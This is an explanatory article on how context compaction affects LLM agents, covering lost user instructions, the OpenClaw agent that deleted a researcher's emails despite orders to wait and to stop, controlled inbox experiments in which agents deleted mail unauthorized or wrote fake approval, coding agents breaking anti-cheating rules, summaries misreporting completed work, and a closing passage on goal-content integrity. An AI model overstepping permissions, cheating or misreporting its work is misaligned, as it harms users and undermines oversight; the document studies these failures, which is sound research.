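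Sound advice can mislead an agent that applies it to the wrong task. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) compares runs of the same task with and without stored memories. In one example, an agent followed advice to wait for the temperature to level off. That makes sense when measuring a melting point, but the task asked only about a threshold, and the agent kept waiting when it already had its answer. *MemSyco-Bench* found that an outdated memory can affect an agent's answer even when the agent recognizes the newer one. This is perhaps the closest parallel to human persistence, in which people may be unable to put a memory aside even when they know it is unhelpful.

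The causes are otherwise very different. In people, strong emotion makes memories last, partly through the amygdala, a brain structure involved in fear. Summaries have no comparable mechanism for selecting what stays, so a trivial mistake can last as long as an important one. Human memories of this kind are also hard to get rid of. Psychologists found that people told not to think about white bears thought about them more afterwards. Anyone who can read and edit an agent's summary can delete a false line, though OpenAI's encrypted summaries don't allow this.

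### Is the list a good guide to compaction?

Blocking has much the same cause in search systems as in people, and the same is probably true of some misattribution in compacting agents. In Spens and Burgess's simulations, a language model that rebuilt stories from their gist added typical events, as people do.

Bias may also have the same cause in agents as in people. In an experiment that Schacter describes, people read that Bob didn't want children and that his girlfriend Margie was horrified to hear it. Some of them then learned that the couple had married, and later recalled a reconciliation that wasn't in the story, such as an agreement to adopt. A compactor also has the outcome of a session in its context when it summarizes the beginning, so it could easily change the beginning to fit. Chen and colleagues found summaries that presented open questions as settled, which is consistent with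 this, though careless summarizing would produce them too.

The other errors resemble compaction failures mainly in their symptoms. In people, transience depends on how much time has passed and how often a memory is used, while compaction removes a great deal at once. Absent-mindedness comes from recording too little. In one study, a stranger asked people for directions, and another man took his place while two others carried a door past. Only 7 of the 15 people noticed the change. The rest had apparently registered little more than the type of person they were talking to. A compactor, by contrast, may leave out a user's instruction even though its input contains the full text.

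At least one paper, *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (Borrill, 2026), applies the seven sins to computers. Borrill pairs blocking with a request for data that times out, suggestibility with a later version of a file overwriting an earlier one, and persistence with a failure to clear out unwanted data. He argues that all seven occur because systems commit to changes without checking back, and he compares false statements by language models to confabulation. The paper is mostly about file storage and email and doesn't discuss compaction. Its explanation also fits some of the sins badly. For example, a request that times out is a failure to read data, which has little to do with whether anyone checked the data when it was written.

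The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) takes almost the opposite view. It says most agent memory systems retrieve stored text word for word, so agents have an accurate record and lack the human capacity for distortion. This may be true of agents that search their records, but a summarizer writes new text, and Chen and colleagues found that it sometimes distorts what the agent needs to know.

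A classification by stage is more useful than Schacter's for repairing an agent. *MemFail* (2026) distinguishes failures of summarizing, storage, retrieval and reasoning. If an agent uses the wrong retry limit, the summary may have dropped the right one, the store may have failed to replace an old value, the search may have missed the right one, or the agent may have read it and reasoned badly. A developer can often check the summary directly, whereas psychologists usually have to infer where memory failed from people's answers. *MemFail* also covers an error that doesn't fit easily into Schacter's list. A compactor can shorten "deathly allergic to peanuts" to "allergic to peanuts", which is true but omits how serious the allergy is. Schacter's list is more useful for asking whether the process behind an error does any good, which *MemFail*'s categories don't address.

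Neither list has a clear place for an invented record of completed work, such as a summary that reports a successful test run when the agent never ran the tests. Schacter counts some false recall as misattribution but treats confabulation separately, as a breakdown of normal memory. *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* distinguishes misremembering from confabulation using the simulation theory of memory, under which a person misremembers when a generally reliable system produces something false, and confabulates when the system is unreliable, even if its output happens to be true.

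By that standard, you can't tell from one false line which kind of error a compactor has made. A compactor that reports test runs correctly 99 times in 100 is misremembering when it gets one wrong, but one that writes "all tests passed" at the end of every coding session is confabulating, even in the sessions where they did pass. Zahn and Chana's model gave no wrong answers to 20 questions, but a model that was wrong 14 per cent of the time would do that about one time in 20. The questions were also about drugs, not about what the model had done. A better test would check the steps that summaries report as completed against the tool calls in the full transcripts.

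## What happens to instructions and promises after compaction?

Summaries often omit a user's instructions about how an agent should work, even when they keep the task itself. In tests, the loss rate ranged from 2 to 100 per cent, depending on the compactor, the kind of instruction and the surrounding history. Agents that have lost an instruction don't always break it, but in one experiment with an email inbox, they did so in more than a third of such cases.

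### Remembering to do something later

Psychologists call remembering to do something later prospective memory. Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel distinguish time-based intentions, such as taking a pill at noon, from event-based ones, such as giving a colleague a message when she comes in. Around 1990, they developed a widely used laboratory test of prospective memory in which people work on another task and have to press a key if a certain word appears.

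People might manage this by monitoring, which means using some of their attention to watch for the cue. In some experiments, people do the main task more slowly when they also have an intention to remember, as we would expect if they were monitoring. The cue might also bring the intention to mind without monitoring, which psychologists call spontaneous retrieval. McDaniel and Einstein think people do both. Someone who is already reading each word for its meaning will probably notice the cue "tortoise" without trying, but if the cue is any word containing the syllable "tor", she has to watch for it.

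External reminders help, like the car alarms that alert a parent to a child in the back seat. They seem to work best when they include both the cue and the action. If-then plans help too. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer found that people are more likely to carry out an intention if they specify the occasion in advance, as in "if I pass the chemist on my way home, I'll collect the prescription". In 2006, he and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of such plans and found a medium-to-large benefit.

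"Don't delete anything until I agree" is a standing prohibition. It has no external cue, whereas a duty to act later usually has one, such as the colleague's arrival. The prohibition applies the whole time and matters most when the agent is about to do the forbidden thing. If the agent forgets to send a report, the user may notice and ask for it, but if it forgets a prohibition, she may find out only after the emails are gone.

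An agent doesn't need to retrieve the prohibition while the user's words are still in its context, but once a summary has dropped them, no cue in the inbox can bring them back. A developer could still supply a cue by making the delete tool require confirmation, which amounts to an if-then plan that the software carries out.

### An agent that didn't wait

In February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw, which can manage email and calendars, began deleting Summer Yue's emails after she had told it to wait for her approval. Yue is a director of alignment at Meta. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she had tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox before letting it work on her real one. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

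Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes the instruction Yue gave the agent, which was to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to". Yue said this had worked for weeks on a toy inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

That explanation is plausible, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) makes clear that it rests on Yue's own account. It also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue twice ordered it to stop, in different words, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. She gave those orders after the compaction that lost her first instruction, so that compaction can't have removed them.

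Afterwards, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her asking it to wait. It replied that it did, and that it had violated her rule. This doesn't show that the instruction survived compaction, because her question repeated it.

### The inbox experiment

*Lost in Context Compaction*, by researchers at Pennsylvania State University and IBM, recreates the incident under controlled conditions. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The agent had access to an inbox of 460 emails, most of them from the archive of the bankrupt energy company Enron, and a delete tool that didn't ask for confirmation. The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest emails to delete, but added "don't act until I tell you to".

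When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarized it with the same request OpenClaw uses. A scripted user then told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions. The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, with differently worded messages such as "Keep going."

| | Sessions with an unauthorized deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
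| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Agents deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 per cent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 per cent), which is good evidence that losing the instruction made deletions more likely.

The contrast between 0 and 30 is less clear than it looks. Each group of five sessions shared the same history before compaction, so the zero comes from 20 separate runs. If agents deleted emails in a tenth of such runs, there would still be about a one in eight chance of seeing no deletions in 20. The agents had also read most of the inbox by the time of compaction, and an agent has more opportunity to start deleting once it has finished reading. The experiment had no comparison group that kept its full history to the end.

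Restating the instruction right after compaction cut the deletions by more than half but didn't stop them. One agent wrote text resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. Another asked for confirmation but called the delete tool in the same turn, and eventually deleted eight emails. The summaries may have contributed. In one session, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam, and a reminder to wait doesn't correct that change.

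### How many instructions survive

The researchers then wrote 15 side constraints (standing instructions like the one about waiting). These covered what an agent may do, what information it may use or reveal, how it should work, which acceptable options it should prefer, and how it should format its answers. Examples include searching the web before answering and never opening files in a confidential folder. They placed each instruction in the first user message of 50 long histories from each of three settings. GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still stated the instruction. A person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with all of them.

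The table shows the percentage of instructions that survived. The histories were about 100,000 tokens long, except for those given to GPT-5.4-mini, which were about 220,000.

| Compactor | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's request | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
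| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's request | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's request | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's request | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's request | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's request | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The paper's headline figure, that compactors keep 17 per cent of instructions, is the average of these 24 numbers. It depends heavily on the choice of compactors, because the open-weight models average 9 per cent and GPT-5.4-mini averages 50 per cent.

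The wording of the prompt that requests the summary makes a large difference in some settings. OpenClaw's prompt has a heading for "Constraints & Preferences", which Anthropic's default lacks. With that heading, GPT-5.4-mini kept nearly every instruction in the research histories but hardly any in the chats. The researchers had made each chat history by joining separate conversations, 128 on average in the 100,000-token versions. A compactor might reasonably have treated an instruction in the first conversation as finished, although the instruction began "For the rest of this session".

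### Length, position and wording

Shorter histories lost fewer instructions. At 10,000 tokens, about 90 per cent survived in the tool-use setting. The summaries hardly grew with the histories. When gpt-oss-120b used OpenClaw's request, its tool-use summaries averaged 533 tokens for histories of 10,000 tokens and 631 for histories of 100,000, so far more material had to fit into about the same space. Compacting earlier would make each summary less likely to lose instructions, but the agent would then compact more often.

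Later instructions were also more likely to survive. With the same compactor, 36 per cent of instructions in the first user message survived, compared with 57 per cent in the middle of the history and 80 per cent in the last message. Halving the length of the history raised survival to 59 per cent for the first message and 70 per cent for the middle, but barely changed it for the last. This is what one would expect if survival depends on distance from the request for a summary.

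Users can make an instruction a little more likely to survive compaction by changing its wording. When gpt-oss-120b used Anthropic's request in the tool-use setting, it kept 9 per cent of plainly worded instructions, 19 per cent of those that began "For the rest of this session" and 22 per cent of those that began "This is an important constraint". Using both phrases raised the figure only to 24 per cent. Repeating an instruction up to about ten times also helped, but repeating it more than about 30 times brought no further gain.

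Telling the compactor to preserve every standing instruction helped more. On the chats, survival rose from 1 to 25 per cent with gpt-oss-120b and from 3 to 38 per cent with Qwen3. Most instructions still disappeared, though the compactor had only one inserted instruction to find.

The researchers also collected 126 instructions that people wrote in real reports of software problems, along with the histories of agents that worked on those problems. No compactor kept more than 29 per cent of these instructions. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5 per cent, apparently because agents sometimes repeated the instruction while they worked.

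### Would the full history have been better?

An instruction can be in the context and still have little effect. To test this, models were asked to choose between a response that followed the instruction and one that broke it. The table shows the percentage of choices that followed the instruction for three models, working either from tool-use histories or from the same set of summaries. About 18 per cent of these summaries kept the instruction.

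| Model | Full history without the instruction | Full history with it | Summary | Summary with the instruction added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.1 | 65.1 | 58.5 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 44.5 | 45.7 | 59.8 | 99.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 37.9 | 39.3 | 45.8 | 99.4 |

An instruction at the start of a 100,000-token history made almost no difference to Qwen3 and Gemma. They did better with the summaries, even though most of the summaries had lost the instruction. So giving these two models their full history back would have made them worse at following instructions, which is what the strongest claim about useful loss requires. But the last column suggests that they needed a short context with the instruction near the end, and that doesn't require losing the instruction. Nobody tried repeating it at the end of the full history, which might have worked just as well.

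Losing the instruction did more harm in a freer test, where gpt-oss-120b could write anything or call a tool. In one case, the user had said to draft messages but never send them, and later asked the agent to email Sarah to say that the user would be late. Working from a summary, the agent sent the email. Over six such instructions, it complied 73 per cent of the time with the full history and 32 per cent with a summary, hardly better than the 28 per cent it managed when nobody had given the instruction. Adding the instruction after the summary raised compliance to nearly 100 per cent. (These figures leave out responses that the judging model couldn't classify.)

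### Keeping instructions outside the summary

To fix this, the researchers keep instructions in a list separate from the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message as it arrives for instructions that would still apply several turns later, even to an unrelated request, and adds them to the list. After each compaction, the harness puts the whole list after the summary, so the compactor never rewrites it.

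This list kept 90 to 95 per cent of the instructions across the three settings, and models that received it made the compliant choice 93 to 96 per cent of the time. The method is fast because the extractor reads only what the user wrote, taking at most 13 seconds for a history of 100,000 tokens.

Like a note on the door, it works because the reminder doesn't depend on the memory that might fail. But it did worst with limits on what the agent may do, such as having to ask before acting, and missed about 12 per cent of them. It could also add instructions that the user meant for only one task, which the survival figures don't measure. If the user later says "go ahead", something has to remove the instruction to wait from the list.

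A complete list still wouldn't guarantee that agents obey it. In the inbox experiment, even with the instruction in their context, agents deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. For actions that are hard to undo, a delete tool that can't run without the user's approval is safer than any reminder.

### Rules in longer tasks

Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on much longer work. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in the coding agent OpenCode on three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent reproduces a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program that it can run but can't see the source code for. In PostTrainBench, it trains a small language model.

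They compared five ways of compacting. In the standard one, the model summarized its own history. Each of the others modified this by clearing old tool results as the agent worked, saving the full history to a file the agent could open later, removing the model's older reasoning before it wrote the summary, or having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summary.

None of these methods beat the standard one. Even the saved file didn't help, and with GPT-5.3-Codex the PaperBench score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Removing old reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.6. Summaries by Haiku also lowered GPT-5.4's score and made no clear difference to Opus 4.6, and they cut GPT-5.3-Codex's score to 0.18.

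The timing of compaction hardly mattered for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, with a window of 400,000 tokens, scored 0.38 on PaperBench when it compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it compacted at 260,000 or later. Gemini compacted too rarely to tell whether timing mattered. The study ran only a few tasks per benchmark, twice each, so it could easily have missed small effects.

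Compaction seems harmless when judged only by the scores of the two models with the largest windows. But each ProgramBench task also comes with three rules against cheating, which appear once, in the first message. The agent may not copy the original program, use the internet, or wrap the original instead of writing its own version.

On average, the first summary of a run left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93, and the thirtieth left out 2.65. The compactor dropped these rules even though it had been directly asked to include constraints that should persist.

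GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. The models also compacted at different rates. With the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times. The averages for late summaries therefore come mostly from the models that drop the most rules, which probably explains some of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65. The rest is what one would expect when each summary builds on the last.

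Salle and colleagues then looked at 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction and that still applied, and a model then checked whether the next summary conveyed them. The summaries lost 19 per cent of the constraints overall. They lost 6.2 per cent of descriptions of features to build, 35.9 per cent of instructions about how to work, and 36.8 per cent of limits on what the agent should do or change. A second judging model put the overall loss higher, at 24.5 per cent, and also found that feature descriptions survived best.

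### Why 17 per cent and 81 per cent?

One study found that compactors keep 17 per cent of users' constraints and the other found 81 per cent, but the studies measured different things and used different compactors.

The lower figure includes two methods that don't summarize and several small models, while the higher one comes from people's real work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The lower figure also covers only instructions separate from the task, whereas more than a third of the constraints behind the higher figure describe features to build, which are part of the task. Without those constraints, the higher figure falls to about 74 per cent. For instructions about how to work, it is 64 per cent.

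The judges also followed different rules. *Lost in Context Compaction* counted an instruction as kept only if the summary stated it, though a paraphrase was enough. For the real sessions, Salle and colleagues also counted constraints that the summary clearly implied.

Finally, most of the instructions in the first study were unrelated to the histories around them. Someone who tells a coding agent to leave the login page alone is talking about the current work, and both she and the agent may mention it again. This difference can't explain the whole gap, though, because compactors kept at most 29 per cent of the instructions from real software reports. The choice of model probably explains much of the gap, but nobody has run both sets of instructions through the same compactors.

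### Do summaries keep only what the agent needs to continue?

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. An agent needs a record of which feature comes next, but it can continue without the rule against using the internet, which it needs only to continue correctly. In terms of rate-distortion theory, such a compactor uses a distortion measure that counts interruptions to the work and ignores rule violations.

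The pattern in the real sessions fits this explanation, and so does the compactors' failure to keep rules when asked to. But other causes would produce a similar pattern. People probably spend more words on the features they want than on how the agent should work, and they may repeat those requests more often. Repetition helps an instruction survive whether or not the agent needs it for the next step. A better test would use rules that appear equally often and in the same places, and vary only whether the next step depends on them.

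If the explanation is right, compactors use their space badly, because they should give priority to what the agent can't find again in its files. They could probably do this without writing longer summaries, since Claude Opus 4.6 received the same request as the other models and never dropped all three rules at once. In terms of the three claims about loss, the missing rules look like a defect.

### Do agents break the rules they have lost?

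A rule missing from the summary does no harm if the agent never has reason to break it. Salle and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6, which kept the rules best, broke them before the first compaction in 10 of its 12 rule-breaking runs on two ProgramBench tasks, so compaction could not have caused those early violations. An agent that is already cheating may also have less reason to restate the rule in its summary, so the violation could cause the omission.

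The order was different with the GPT models, which began breaking the rule before the first compaction in only 1 of their 21 rule-breaking runs. In 15 runs, they began after a summary that had dropped the rule. But these models drop most rules from their summaries most of the time, so a violation would usually follow such a summary even if the summary didn't cause it.

Salle and colleagues therefore looked at what happened after each compaction in runs with no earlier violations. Agents broke a rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6 per cent) when the summary had dropped it, and in 3 of 1,040 (0.3 per cent) when the summary had kept it. In the real sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29 per cent) and 26 of the 137 that the summaries had kept (19 per cent). As expected, violations were more common for dropped rules in both comparisons, but both differences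 could easily be due to chance.

The inbox experiment found a much larger difference, perhaps because its task led directly to the forbidden action. For an agent with a list of unwanted emails and a delete tool, deleting them is the obvious next step, while an agent rebuilding a program can work for hours without needing the internet. If so, the harm from a lost prohibition would depend mostly on how strongly the task leads to the forbidden action, and an average over many rules would hide the few that matter. The experiments also used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

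### Promises the agent makes

Neither study tests the agent's own promises, and direct evidence about them seems to be lacking. Salle and colleagues told their model to ignore any constraint that only the agent had stated. The extractor in *Lost in Context Compaction* uses the agent's messages only to interpret the user's, so it wouldn't store a promise either.

Suppose the inbox agent says, before the user has thought of it, "I'll show you the full list before I delete anything." The user is reassured and gives no instruction of her own. If the summary omits the promise, a list of her instructions won't contain it, yet she will remember it and rely on it. (The cognitive scientists Johannes Mahr and Gergely Csibra connect human episodic memory with keeping track of this kind of obligation.)

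A promise to act later has the same problem in another form. An agent might say it will run the tests once more before finishing, but if the summary omits that promise, reaching the end of the task won't remind the agent of it. A harness could save the promise on a checklist and show it to the agent before it finishes. Researchers could test this fairly simply by getting agents to make promises during long tasks, compacting their histories, and counting how many promises appear in the summaries and how many the agents keep.

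After apologizing, Yue's agent promised that it wouldn't happen again and told her it had written her rule into a file called MEMORY.md. Tom's Hardware notes that text in this file effectively survives compaction, whereas her original instruction had been only in the chat. The next compaction could remove the apology and the promise, but the agent would still have the rule.

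## What does a compacted agent still know about itself?

The next compaction could also have removed any record that Yue's agent had broken her rule. If she had then asked which emails it had deleted, it might not have known. An agent can forget what it has done and still know enough about the task to keep working.

An agent can have self-knowledge in this sense without being conscious. It only has to answer questions about itself correctly, or act as though it knew the answers, in ways someone can check.

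| What the agent should know | How to check it | A possible error in the inbox case |
|---|---|---|
| What it has done | Compare its account with its tool calls | It says it opened 400 emails when it opened 150 |
| What it tried without success | Look for the failed attempts in the transcript | It tries again to open a folder that needs a password |
| Why it decided as it did | Find the reason it gave at the time | It lists an email for deletion but can't say why |
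| What it can do | Have it try | It offers to restore deleted emails but has no tool for that |
| How sure it should be | Compare its stated confidence with how often it is right | It is as sure about emails it judged by subject line as about those it read |

Compaction doesn't change a model's general sense of its abilities, which comes from its training and from the list of tools in every prompt. But what the agent has learned about its abilities during the session, such as which folder it can't open, exists only in the history, so compaction can lose it.

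### Knowing one's character without remembering one's life

People can also know what they are like without remembering what they have done. *Decisions and the Evolution of Memory* (Klein, Cosmides and colleagues, 2002) describes K.C., who permanently lost his episodic memory after a motorcycle accident. His personality also changed markedly, yet he could describe his new personality quite accurately, judging by his mother's ratings. Another patient, W.J., temporarily lost her episodic memory after a head injury. Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996) reported that she rated her own traits much the same way during her amnesia as after it.

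So a summary of someone's character can survive without the episodes behind it, and K.C.'s case suggests that it can even change to fit events the person doesn't remember. Klein and colleagues argue that people keep the episodes because a summary lets them answer expected questions quickly but can't cover every question. Suppose your colleague Rhonda told you terrible things about Adam, and you later learn that she has been stalking him. You can correct your opinion of Adam only if you remember which parts of it came from her.

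Episodes also show where a generalization stops applying. Someone planning a relaxed dinner may know that her friend Demi is usually calm, but it helps to remember the times Demi got upset when they talked about abortion. According to Klein and colleagues' scope hypothesis, when people retrieve a summary of someone's character, they also retrieve episodes that go against it.

Klein, Cosmides and colleagues (2001), in *Priming Exceptions*, tested this with 18 students and 96 adjectives such as "kind". In the critical trials, students first either judged whether a word described them or thought about its meaning. They then recalled an incident in which they had behaved in that way or in the opposite way, and pressed a key when they had one in mind. Students took 5.3 seconds to recall an opposite incident after judging themselves and 6.8 seconds after thinking about the meaning. For incidents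 that matched the word, the first task made no reliable difference to recall time.

In a second experiment, the students judged whether traits described their mothers. When a trait described a mother very well, judging it sped up recall of incidents that contradicted it, as before. When it described her only moderately well, judging it sped up recall of incidents that matched it. The researchers had predicted this second result, because people probably have no summary for such traits and must look for examples.

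One result fits the hypothesis less well. For a student who is hardly ever rude, the exceptions are the times she was rude, but asking such students whether they were rude made them quicker to recall being polite, which is how they usually behave. Klein and colleagues say that the useful episodes are those that go against the trait being asked about, whether or not the summary describes the person as having that trait. Perhaps a question about rudeness simply prompts people to look for counterexamples, though that wouldn't explain the results for traits that described mothers moderately well. The students also didn't report what they remembered, and the experiments didn't test whether recalling exceptions made anyone's judgments more accurate.

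The hypothesis supports compacting experience into general rules and suggests keeping the exceptions too. Once the inbox agent has a rule that shop newsletters are clutter, a record of 200 more useless newsletters adds little, but a record of the one that contained a refund code shows where the rule fails. Exceptions aren't always enough, though. To find out which opinions came from Rhonda, you also need to remember the ordinary conversations. People can go back to those episodes, but a compacted agent's only record of its past is usually the summary, as *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes.

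### Doing the same work twice

*T1* (2026), a paper on training agents that work through text commands, reports that agents repeated finished work after losing most of their history. The requested summary length didn't fit the context budget, so 98.3 per cent of attempts to write a full summary failed, and the system kept only a short fragment. The average run grew from 22 turns to 30.

Ordinary summaries can lead to repetition too. In their CompAct-Bench study, Chen and colleagues had a model read what agents did after compaction, without showing it the summaries. Agents repeated finished work in 54.8 per cent of the failed runs in which they could have done so. The rate was 18.2 percentage points higher when the summary had left out an important fact, and 13.8 points higher when it had misreported the agent's progress.

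Better summaries may reduce this repetition. *CompactionRL* (2026) trains a model both to do the task and to write summaries, and reports less redundant exploration after compaction. The summaries grew longer and more detailed during this training, but became shorter when summary writing wasn't trained. The paper seems to infer the drop in repetition from the number of tool calls, which is indirect evidence.

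An agent can also repeat work when the summary keeps a fact but loses the decision that followed from it. In one of Chen and colleagues' search tasks, the agent was looking for an article with seven authors about a trial that had excluded 63 people. It found an article with the right number of exclusions but eight authors, and decided to look for another. All twelve compactors mentioned the eight authors. Three made clear that this was the wrong article, one listed the mismatch without suggesting a next step, and eight left open the possibility that it was the right one.

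The agent found the right article with all four summaries in the first group, but with only three of the eight that left the question open. With the other five, it used up all 39 of its remaining steps. A test that counted facts would have scored all twelve summaries alike. However, if the wording had no effect, all four in the first group would still have succeeded about one time in 14. Chen and colleagues also chose this case because it illustrated the problem clearly.

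Reasons for decisions are harder to study. The closest to a direct test is an experiment by Salle and colleagues, in which removing older reasoning before summarizing hurt GPT-5.4's performance but made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.6's.

### Taking credit for an answer it doesn't have

In another of Chen and colleagues' search tasks, the agent's summaries clearly misattributed its own guess to the user. The user asked about a school with a Latin name, founded in the 1990s by merging a girls' and a boys' school, in a town whose history went back to the later 19th century. The agent guessed that this might be a gold-rush town and put the phrase in its searches. Every summary after that listed the gold rush as one of the user's clues.

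The user's question was still in the context word for word, so the agent could have seen that it didn't mention gold. Even so, nine of the continued runs settled on a school in a gold-rush town, though that school had formed from three schools, not two. The right school was in a South African mining town, and one agent found it by looking in such places, so the false clue may have helped that agent. People make a similar mistake when they remember an idea but forget that it was their own. A compactor could avoid this mistake by writing "the agent guessed".

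In the same task, two summaries were biased in the agent's favour. Just before compaction, the agent had come across Emmanuel College, which fitted two of the clues but failed two others ("Emmanuel", for example, is Hebrew). In the original run, the agent didn't accept this school and kept searching. But one compactor listed it under the heading "Answer Identified", and another wrote that all the main points matched. With each of these summaries, the agent submitted the wrong answer after two steps.

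Summaries seem to present unresolved questions as settled much more often than they drop or reopen settled ones. The first error appeared in 57 per cent of runs that failed by ending early and 46 per cent of those that ran out of steps. The second appeared in at most 4 per cent of either group. Part of this difference may arise because an unfinished task contains more open questions than settled ones.

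None of the twelve compactors had done the work it was summarizing, so this wasn't the self-favouring seen in people, who often remember their own past as better than it was. The compactors may just have tended to write a tidy story rather than an inconclusive one. Researchers could test whether models summarize their own work more favourably by having each one summarize both its own runs and another model's.

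Rereading a history can also correct an agent's view of its work. In a 145-round search, the agent had passed over two results that together pointed to the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol identified them while summarizing the history, and wrote that the agent had overlooked them and that the solution still needed confirmation. The agent then answered correctly in three steps, compared with 49 in the original run. No other compactor made the connection.

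### Checking the summary against the agent's next steps

Once an agent is working from a summary, its behaviour is a poor test of whether the summary is right. If the summary includes a claim that the agent has found the answer, the agent will act as though it has. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the agent continue from its full history while the compactor writes the summary. The agent usually takes two to four more steps in that time, without seeing the summary.

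A judge then compares the summary with those steps. By default, the judge is the same model as the agent, but with its own prompt. It checks whether the summary supports the same plan and includes the facts the agent has just relied on. If the summary passes, the agent continues from it, with the new steps added. If it fails, the system first uses the judge's diagnosis to repair the summary.

In one example of ordinary compaction, an agent was looking for a first name that two people shared. It had partly verified "Tom" and had not yet checked "Declan" or "Brian". The summary listed only Declan and Brian as awaiting verification, and the agent never returned to Tom, which was the right answer. An agent with its full history would have gone on checking Tom, so the judge would have had good reason to reject that summary.

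Slipstream did better than ordinary compaction in all twelve comparisons that Chen, Pan and colleagues ran, with two fairly small open-weight models. It raised the success rate by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on coding tasks and by 1.3 to 4.6 points on web searches. It also cut the total time by 11 to 40 per cent, because the agent didn't have to wait for the compactor. When the researchers kept the compactor running in parallel but removed the judge, the agent was still faster but succeeded about as often as with ordinary compaction. The higher success rate therefore seems to come from checking the summaries.

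The judge rejected 5.4 to 8.5 per cent of summaries on coding tasks, and fewer on search tasks. Rejections could still affect many runs, because the agents compacted often. With five compactions per run and a 7 per cent rejection rate, about 30 per cent of runs would include a repaired summary.

Slipstream can protect only the knowledge that an agent uses soon after compaction. Chen, Pan and colleagues found that the first visible sign of an error came within one step in 97 per cent of search cases and within three steps in 88 per cent of coding cases. But an agent that has ruled out an approach has little reason to mention it in its next few steps. A summary that omits the failed attempt could therefore pass Slipstream's check, and the agent might try the same thing again an hour later. The check would probably also miss the omission if a summary left out which emails the inbox agent had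 opened, because the agent may not need that information until the user asks.

### Does the agent trust its record less?

An agent should usually be less sure about its past when it has only a summary of it. None of these studies measured whether agents become less confident in their own record after compaction.

Chen and colleagues found that agents tried to reconstruct earlier facts or progress in 95 per cent of the failed runs where the question applied, so the agents often seem to have noticed that something was missing. But in 46 per cent, they acted on an unproven idea as if they had established it.

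In another task, eleven of the twelve summaries led the agent to submit a wrong answer early, typically with more than 80 steps left. In the original run, the agent had ruled out its first candidates by insisting on independent evidence. Chen and colleagues conclude that the summaries lost the agent's practice of testing an answer before submitting it. However, the agent tested these candidates this way only after the point of compaction, so the summarized history may not have contained much of a rule to preserve.

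A direct test would be to ask agents about their own earlier steps, with the full history and with a summary, and have them give a probability that each answer is right. The penalty for each answer would be the squared gap between that probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose an agent is right 70 per cent of the time after compaction. Its average penalty is 0.27 if it always claims to be 95 per cent sure, and 0.21 if it always claims 70 per cent. Always claiming 50 per cent would give no information about which answers to trust, but the penalty would be 0.25, still lower than the overconfident agent's.

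The questions should cover steps that the summary describes incorrectly as well as steps it leaves out, because a false statement gives an agent less reason for doubt than a gap does.

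## Would a goal-directed agent agree to be summarized?

A summary can change an agent's goal as well as its record of what it has done. For example, a request to suggest deletions can become "clean up the inbox". An agent that could foresee this might have a reason to object, because its later self would pursue a different goal. Researchers described a version of this argument long before anyone compacted a language model's history.

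### Goal-content integrity

Someone who wants her garden to flourish has a reason not to take a pill that would make her indifferent to plants. After taking it, she would stop watering the garden, and it would suffer.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect their goals for the same reason. He calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot that resists being changed to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

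An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. Bostrom (2012) calls this goal-content integrity in *The Superintelligent Will*. The argument doesn't cover subgoals, which a sensible agent revises whenever it learns something relevant.

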